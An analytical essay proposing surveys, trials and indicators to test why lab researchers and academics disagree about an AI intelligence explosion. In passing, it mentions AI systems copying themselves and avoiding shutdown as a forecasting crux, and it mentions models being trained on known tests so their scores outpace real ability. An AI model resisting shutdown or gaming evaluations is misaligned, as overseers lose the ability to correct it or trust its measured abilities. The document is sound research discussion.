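Likewise, if professors would doubt an explosion whatever the evidence, their doubts aren't evidence against one. But anyone can check an argument about computing power or diminishing returns without knowing who made it. Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a result themselves, as is often the case with figures from inside a lab. Anthropic had an obvious interest in exaggerating how much its models speed up research, so it is easier to believe its statement that overall progress was well short of twice as fast.

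## How could the disagreement be tested?

Testing why lab staff and academics disagree requires different studies from testing who is right. If academics adopted the labs' view after reading internal data, access to that data would explain much of the disagreement, but both groups might still be wrong about explosive progress. An experiment might also find that progress slows once AI does all the research, without explaining why many lab researchers expected it to speed up.

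### Asking both groups the same questions

Existing studies have either asked open questions or mixed lab staff with the rest of the industry. A better survey would pick researchers at random from frontier labs and university AI departments, then match them by seniority, subfield and city. The organisers might pair a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London with a lecturer at a London university who finished a doctorate in the same year and works on the same topic. They shouldn't match people by computing budget or access to unreleased models, because differences in these may cause the disagreement, and matching on them would hide it.

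Researchers in both groups could answer the same two questions, one about automation and one about its effects. The first is how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, AI systems at some company will do all of its AI research and engineering. The second is how likely progress would be to become at least ten times as fast within two years, assuming that this has happened and that the company's stock of chips grows no faster than before.

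Suppose lab researchers on average put the chance of automation at 70% and the chance that explosive progress would follow at 60%, while academics put them at 40% and 30%. Multiplying gives a 42% chance of both for the lab researchers and 12% for the academics, a 3.5-fold difference. Views about automation contribute a factor of 1.75, and views about what follows contribute a factor of 2. If the academics adopted only the lab researchers' estimate for automation, their combined estimate would rise to just 21%.

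"Ten times as fast" also needs a measure. Chan and colleagues say in a note that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work. One candidate is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, which better software now halves about every 4.5 months. Ten times that pace would mean halving it about every two weeks. After three months at that pace, the requirement would have fallen about 100-fold, which would be hard to mistake for ordinary progress.

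Getting people to answer may be harder than writing the questions. Only about 14% of the researchers Field and colleagues invited took part, and about 2% of those METR emailed for its productivity survey. The organisers could pay participants well, then ask a random sample of those who refused one short question. If their answers differed a lot from the participants', the main results would need a large correction.

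### Letting academics see inside

A randomised trial could test whether access to labs' internal information explains the gap. Suppose 88 academics who work on AI took part. Half of them, chosen at random, would spend four weeks with a lab's newest unreleased model, its records of successful and failed experiments, and its figures on how it divides computing power. The other half would spend four weeks studying the best public material. All 88 would estimate the probability of explosive AI progress before and after the four weeks.

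Suppose lab researchers put the chance of an explosion at 60% and academics start at 15%, a gap of 45 points. If the academics with access move to 30% and the comparison group stays at 15%, access has closed a third of the gap. If the comparison group also moves, perhaps to 18% after a month of thinking about the subject, access accounts for only 12 of the 15 points.

The number of people needed depends on how much individual answers vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 15-point shift, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, each group needs

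n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 15² ≈ 44 people.

Detecting a 5-point shift would take nearly 400 people per group, more than any lab is likely to let in. Adjusting for each person's starting answer reduces the number needed. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about 23 people per group are enough to detect the 15-point shift.

If the shift closed a third of the gap, the rest could still reflect experience rather than bias, because lab staff have watched AI improve for years and four weeks of reading can't reproduce that. The shift might also not come from the data, since academics who spend a month among confident lab researchers may absorb their opinions. To test for this, some participants could spend the month at the lab with only public material. If their views shifted as much as those of the people who saw the company's records, the records would have added little.

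An outside evaluator could choose which experiments the academics see by drawing them at random from the company's records, so that the lab can't pick its best months. Lab researchers could also do the reverse, with half of them spending four weeks working through the best outside analyses of diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. They might lower their estimates of the chance of explosive progress by as much as the academics raise theirs.

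### Following people into and out of labs

Surveying the same people repeatedly could separate what they believed before joining a lab from what they came to believe there. For example, doctoral students who later join frontier labs might put the chance of explosive AI progress at 45% while still studying, and those who stay in universities might put it at 20%. If their answers three years later were 60% and 25%, the gap would be 35 points, 25 of which existed before anyone joined a lab. Selection would then explain most of the gap, and time inside the lab would explain at most ten points.

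If 15% of doctoral students join frontier labs, such a study would need about 300 students to include 45 who join. It should survey them several times before they graduate, because students whose estimates are already rising may be the ones who apply to labs. Without those earlier surveys, the rise in their estimates would look like an effect of the job.

Tracking people who leave labs would also help. If their estimates fall quickly towards those of their new colleagues without new evidence, the lab's culture or pay probably influenced their earlier estimates. If they keep their estimates for years, they are more likely to have learned something they still find convincing. Some people leave because their views have already changed, though, so the organisers would need to know their estimates from well before they resigned.

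A study that starts with students would take years, and lab researchers expect AI to have transformed the field by then. The LEAP panel might allow a quicker study, because it has surveyed the same people since 2025 and recorded where they worked. If members have since moved between universities and labs, their forecasts from before and after the move could be compared. The panel includes only 20 staff from the five named companies, so few members will have moved, but a survey company could copy the approach with a larger group.

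### What happened in an earlier attempt

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and asked them to find out why. The method would also suit the dispute over explosive progress, though the groups were not lab staff and academics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing by text and video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

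The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the small movement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could also summarise the other side's case well.

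The participants mainly looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of opponents.

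That 5% is an average over the possible answers, so it can be low even if one of them would close much of the gap. For example, if a finding had a 10% chance of occurring and would halve the gap, while its absence would change nothing, the average would be 5%.

The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Popular subjects such as AI's economic effects in the next few years were weak cruxes. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted forecasts that depend on long chains of theoretical reasoning.

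The case for an intelligence explosion is such a chain, so a repeat with lab researchers and professors could run into the same difficulty. But the dispute would concern years rather than most of a century, and experiments could test several steps in the argument. The organisers should choose participants who disagree about what happens after full automation. Otherwise the participants could spend most of the eight weeks arguing about how soon automation will arrive.

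### Experiments on AI research itself

Ho and Whitfill think that more theory and statistics on existing data will add little to the debate, and that experiments would now add more. When they re-estimated returns to research using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025, instead of counts of published papers, their figures implied an r close to 1. That is the border between acceleration and slowdown, so the estimate doesn't settle which to expect.

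With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. In the simplest model in which labour can partly replace computing power, r falls by computing power's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two-thirds. Their central estimates would drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low to sustain an explosion driven by software. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months, but they don't reduce r in this way because they ignore shortages of computing power for simplicity.

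The two-thirds figure rests on the assumption that companies buy chips and hire researchers in competitive markets. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the figure instead, by giving different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If two-thirds is right, the simplest version of the model predicts that teams with ten times as much computing power as others will do about 4.6 times as much effective research. If they do only 1.3 times as much, chips matter far less, and a large automated workforce could make rapid progress without new chips.

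Another experiment could measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better data. A group could train four models of the same size, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. If the new data produced most of the improvement even with the old algorithms, data would matter more than algorithms.

A third proposal is to check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Universities can do this up to a certain size, but Ho and Whitfill point out that the final check needs a frontier-scale training run, which very few organisations can afford. A lab could answer part of the question without a new experiment by publishing a list of the last 100 ideas it tried at both sizes, with the outcome of each. This would give outsiders better evidence than any current estimate.

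Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the disagreement, because people might still interpret the results with a faulty model. A commenter on their post doubted that such experiments were feasible and suggested studying what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for many examples and its difficulty in learning continuously on the job. That would help with the dispute about automation but provide little evidence about what happens to progress once those barriers are gone.

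### Trials inside the labs

One of the nonprofit researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought it would be most useful to measure uplift directly at frontier companies. That has become hard to do, as METR found when it tried to repeat its productivity trial, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. A lab could avoid this problem by varying which AI people use. It could give a new internal model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest.

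The trial should measure research results, such as how much less computing power a team needs to train a model of a given ability, because AI can help a team write much more code without improving its research. Judges should not know which model each team used. The lab would repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

These repeated trials could show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose the new model scores 4.5 points higher than the old one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference that Cunningham and colleagues associate with a doubling of software efficiency. On their assumptions, teams with the new model would have to be about twice as productive as teams with the old one for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. A 20% gain would fall far short, even if everyone on the teams felt they were working much faster.

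*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends a wider comparison between people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI did as well alone as with a human partner, people would no longer be contributing much to those tasks. The result would depend on the tasks, because vague projects that take months favour collaboration and well-defined ones favour AI alone. It would also depend on how skilled the people were, which makes trials from different years hard to compare.

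Companies have reasons to hesitate before publishing the results. If people working with AI do much better than AI alone, that undermines the marketing of AI agents. If AI alone does better, the public may worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable explosion in AI progress. A lab is more likely to publish an inconvenient result if it announces the trial beforehand.

### What companies could count

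Two of the five people who wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also signed the paper on the intelligence explosion. They propose 14 indicators, some of which concern whether people can still supervise AI research. These six bear most directly on the dispute about explosive progress:

| Indicator | What a faster, more automated lab might show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | A steeper fall each year | Better data or larger training runs can also cause it |
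| Computing power for AI that works inside the company | A rise relative to the amount serving customers | Customer demand may have changed |
| Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | A rise | Chips may cost more, or training runs may be larger |
| Researchers' working time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | The company's priorities may have changed |
| Number of researchers | A fall | People may stay in demand until the last tasks are automated |
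| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run | A larger part | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |

The first indicator is the closest to a direct measure of progress, but it depends on the size of the models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing power. A company that bought more chips could therefore report a jump in software efficiency without discovering anything new.

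Most of the indicators also lag behind events, and progress may not rise steadily with automation. AI could do nearly all the research while the pace still depended on how quickly people chose its direction. The indicators would then show a lot of automation and little acceleration, as a sceptic would expect. If AI later took over choosing the direction, progress might speed up dramatically while the indicators barely changed.

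Outsiders can track some indicators without the companies' cooperation. They can already estimate how many researchers a company employs from public profiles, and how much it spends on computing from financial reports. These estimates are rough, but a company that reported very different figures would have to explain why.

### Reporting and outside evaluators

Governments could require companies to report such numbers in a standard form. Chan and colleagues want the reports to include the breakdown of R&D spending that outsiders need to estimate r. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Many of the interviewed researchers would probably approve. Field and colleagues found that almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, though they were split over fixed limits on AI research.

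Figures for each company would help more with this dispute than industry totals. If one lab's progress accelerated while four others slowed down, the total might look steady. Quarterly reports could also arrive too late, because at ten times today's pace, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress.

Reports also depend on the companies' honesty. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that is raising money is tempted to overstate it. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies, as American bank supervisors place staff inside the banks they oversee.

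The labs have promised some outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

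METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which began before the September pledge, gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. It gave a wide range for the company's speed-up, and one assessment can't show whether progress is accelerating. If METR repeated the assessment every quarter using the same method, a steady rise in its estimates would be some evidence of acceleration, even if each estimate remained uncertain.

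To test this disagreement, evaluators would need access to records of failed experiments and the right to publish their conclusions about returns to research. Checking only whether a model is dangerous could be valuable, but it might do nothing to resolve the disagreement.

### Have the milestones from 2025 arrived?

In 22 of the 25 interviews, people discussed what would signal rapid progress or change their minds. Some of the milestones they named were specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

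One was a lab researcher's 40-hour time horizon, meaning AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-5, released in the month the interviews began, at 214 minutes with a 50% success rate. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered its recent figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

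Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months, and Anthropic puts it at four. At either rate, AI would have passed 40 hours in the summer of 2026, well before the spring 2027 date implied by the researcher's guess of five doublings. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm this extrapolation, and METR said the figures it published in June for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

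The answer also depends heavily on the success rate required. Around March 2026, the best models could complete tasks of 12 hours or more with 50% success. That month, Chan, Padarath and colleagues reported that the most advanced model could complete tasks of up to 1 hour and 10 minutes with 80% success. Reaching 40 hours from there would take about five doublings, or until late 2027 at four months each. The lab researcher was talking about 50% success, but a sceptic who wanted AI that can be left alone for a week would reasonably ask for a higher rate.

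The professor at a Chinese university proposed a milestone in which AI writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks. Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that the volume is no longer remarkable. But the company's figures count code that staff accepted, which can still contain mistakes. Taken literally, most human programmers would also fail the milestone, because they rarely write 10,000 lines without an error. A fairer version would give AI a full specification and check its program against tests the AI had never seen.

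A nonprofit researcher wanted to see AI train a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) almost entirely by itself, even if not reliably. The published evidence covers parts of this job. Agents have sped up the training of much smaller models, and OpenAI says it uses agents to help train its future systems. Neither shows an agent training a model of that size from start to finish without help. A lab could demonstrate this publicly at fairly low cost.

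The sceptical doctoral student wanted AI to propose a new approach to post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a useful one, and show that it works in models with about 30 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper is a much smaller achievement than a new approach to training. The agents that Anthropic set to work on the problem of supervising stronger models came closer, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of commercial size, and the student required success at that size.

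A researcher at a big technology company would "maybe" agree that an explosion was getting closer if AI became good at judging research ideas, especially in fields it hadn't been trained on. This has partly happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two supplied ideas is easier than finding a good one.

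AI has moved quickly towards the milestones for long pieces of work, and less clearly towards those for original research. This should make people who doubted automation less confident in that doubt. It is much weaker evidence about an explosion, because all five milestones concern what AI can do, not whether improvements become harder to find.

### What would count against each side?

Anyone who doubts that AI can take over research should change their mind if agents repeatedly finish open-ended projects that the researchers who posed the questions accept as good work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two projects, and those researchers rejected the agents' work on both. Running twenty projects a year with the latest models, graded by people who don't know whether AI did the work, would show whether the agents are catching up.

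Someone who expects automation but not an explosion would need different evidence to change their mind. The best evidence would come from a lab whose stock of chips hardly grew while its use of AI systems as researchers rose tenfold. If the lab found improvements several times as fast, and continued to after the easy ones were gone, diminishing returns would look much weaker than that person had assumed. If it found them only slightly faster, people who expect an explosion should lower their estimates. The same is true if most methods discovered in small experiments failed in large models, or if AI did nearly all of a company's research for a year or two and software improved no faster than before.

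After full automation, researchers could soon tell the two views apart by measuring the pace of software progress. In the growth model, if the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the third takes about 2.6 months if r is 1.4 but 6.8 months if r is 0.7.

To see this difference, researchers would need to measure software progress the same way throughout. Current estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year, or doubling times of 7.6 to 3.6 months, so comparing one group's early estimate with another group's later one could show an acceleration or a slowdown that never happened. The result would also come late, because by the third doubling the world would already have had fully automated AI research for most of a year or longer.

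Another record benchmark score or another large increase in the amount of code is consistent with both views, so neither should change anyone's opinion much. A year without explosive progress is also weak evidence against a prediction that it will happen in 2033.

A trial could give academics a lab's records to read and measure how much their estimates change. If their estimates hardly changed, lab researchers could no longer say that outsiders disagree because they haven't seen the evidence. If the academics moved most of the way to the labs' estimate, it would be hard to explain the labs' confidence by money or groupthink.

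### How a test could go wrong

Companies and their models could both distort the results. A lab that knows which tests outsiders will use can train its models on similar ones, making scores rise faster than the models' ability to do research. Evaluators can write new tasks and keep them secret, but will have to keep replacing them as models improve.

Secrecy could make the results of the trial with academics less convincing, because participants would probably have to sign agreements not to reveal what they had read. If a professor announced that her estimate had risen from 15% to 40% but couldn't explain why, her colleagues might conclude that the lab had impressed her with a good presentation. The organisers could reduce this suspicion by agreeing with the lab in advance on a few summary figures that participants may publish, such as the share of small-scale discoveries that also worked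 in large models.

Vague definitions would let both sides claim to be right. If AI became three times as fast at improving other AI, some people would call this the start of an explosion and others a productivity gain. But a forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger people have in mind. For example, the computing power a lab needs for one test might halve every two weeks while its models got no better at anything else. Using several measures, chosen before anyone knows the results, would make people less likely to mistake such narrow progress for an explosion.

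### Why people might still disagree

Even a good test might leave the gap almost as wide as before. Suppose lab researchers put the chance of explosive progress at 60% and academics put it at 15%. An experiment then produces a result that both groups agree is four times as likely if explosive progress is coming as if it is not. If both groups update correctly, their odds quadruple, which raises the lab researchers' estimate to 86% and the academics' to 41%. The gap shrinks by less than one percentage point.

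More results of the same strength would eventually bring them together, provided that each one is independent of the others:

| Results in favour of an explosion | Lab researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% |
| One | 86% | 41% |
| Two | 96% | 74% |
| Three | 99% | 92% |

Evidence against an explosion would close the gap sooner than evidence for one, because the academics' estimate is already low. A single result four times as likely without an explosion as with one would lower the lab researchers' estimate from 60% to 27% and the academics' from 15% to 4%.

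The groups may also disagree about what a result means. If the academics think the result is only 1.5 times as likely with an explosion as without one, their estimate rises to just 21%, and the gap widens from 45 points to 65. Such a disagreement could easily arise if a lab automates 90% of its research without speeding up. One person may see a final obstacle that is about to disappear, while another sees proof that the obstacles are what matter.

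Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. In its report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), CSET concluded that new data on automation might not resolve the disagreement, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. It also concluded that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but still considered better indicators worth having.

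Before an experiment begins, each participant could at least write down how likely every possible result is if explosive progress is coming and if it isn't. Anyone who later dismissed an unwelcome result would have to explain why they had called it informative. These estimates might also show that two people expect the same results whether or not explosive progress is coming, in which case the experiment wouldn't test their disagreement and they would need to design another.

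Some people may wait to see whether their colleagues change their minds. In the collaboration on AI risk, whether their own peers would do so was one of the most informative cruxes for both groups. It makes sense to follow a colleague who has read records you can't see. But if professors are all waiting for one another, the reactions of a few respected academics who visited a lab could shift opinion in their field, in either direction, by more than the evidence justified.
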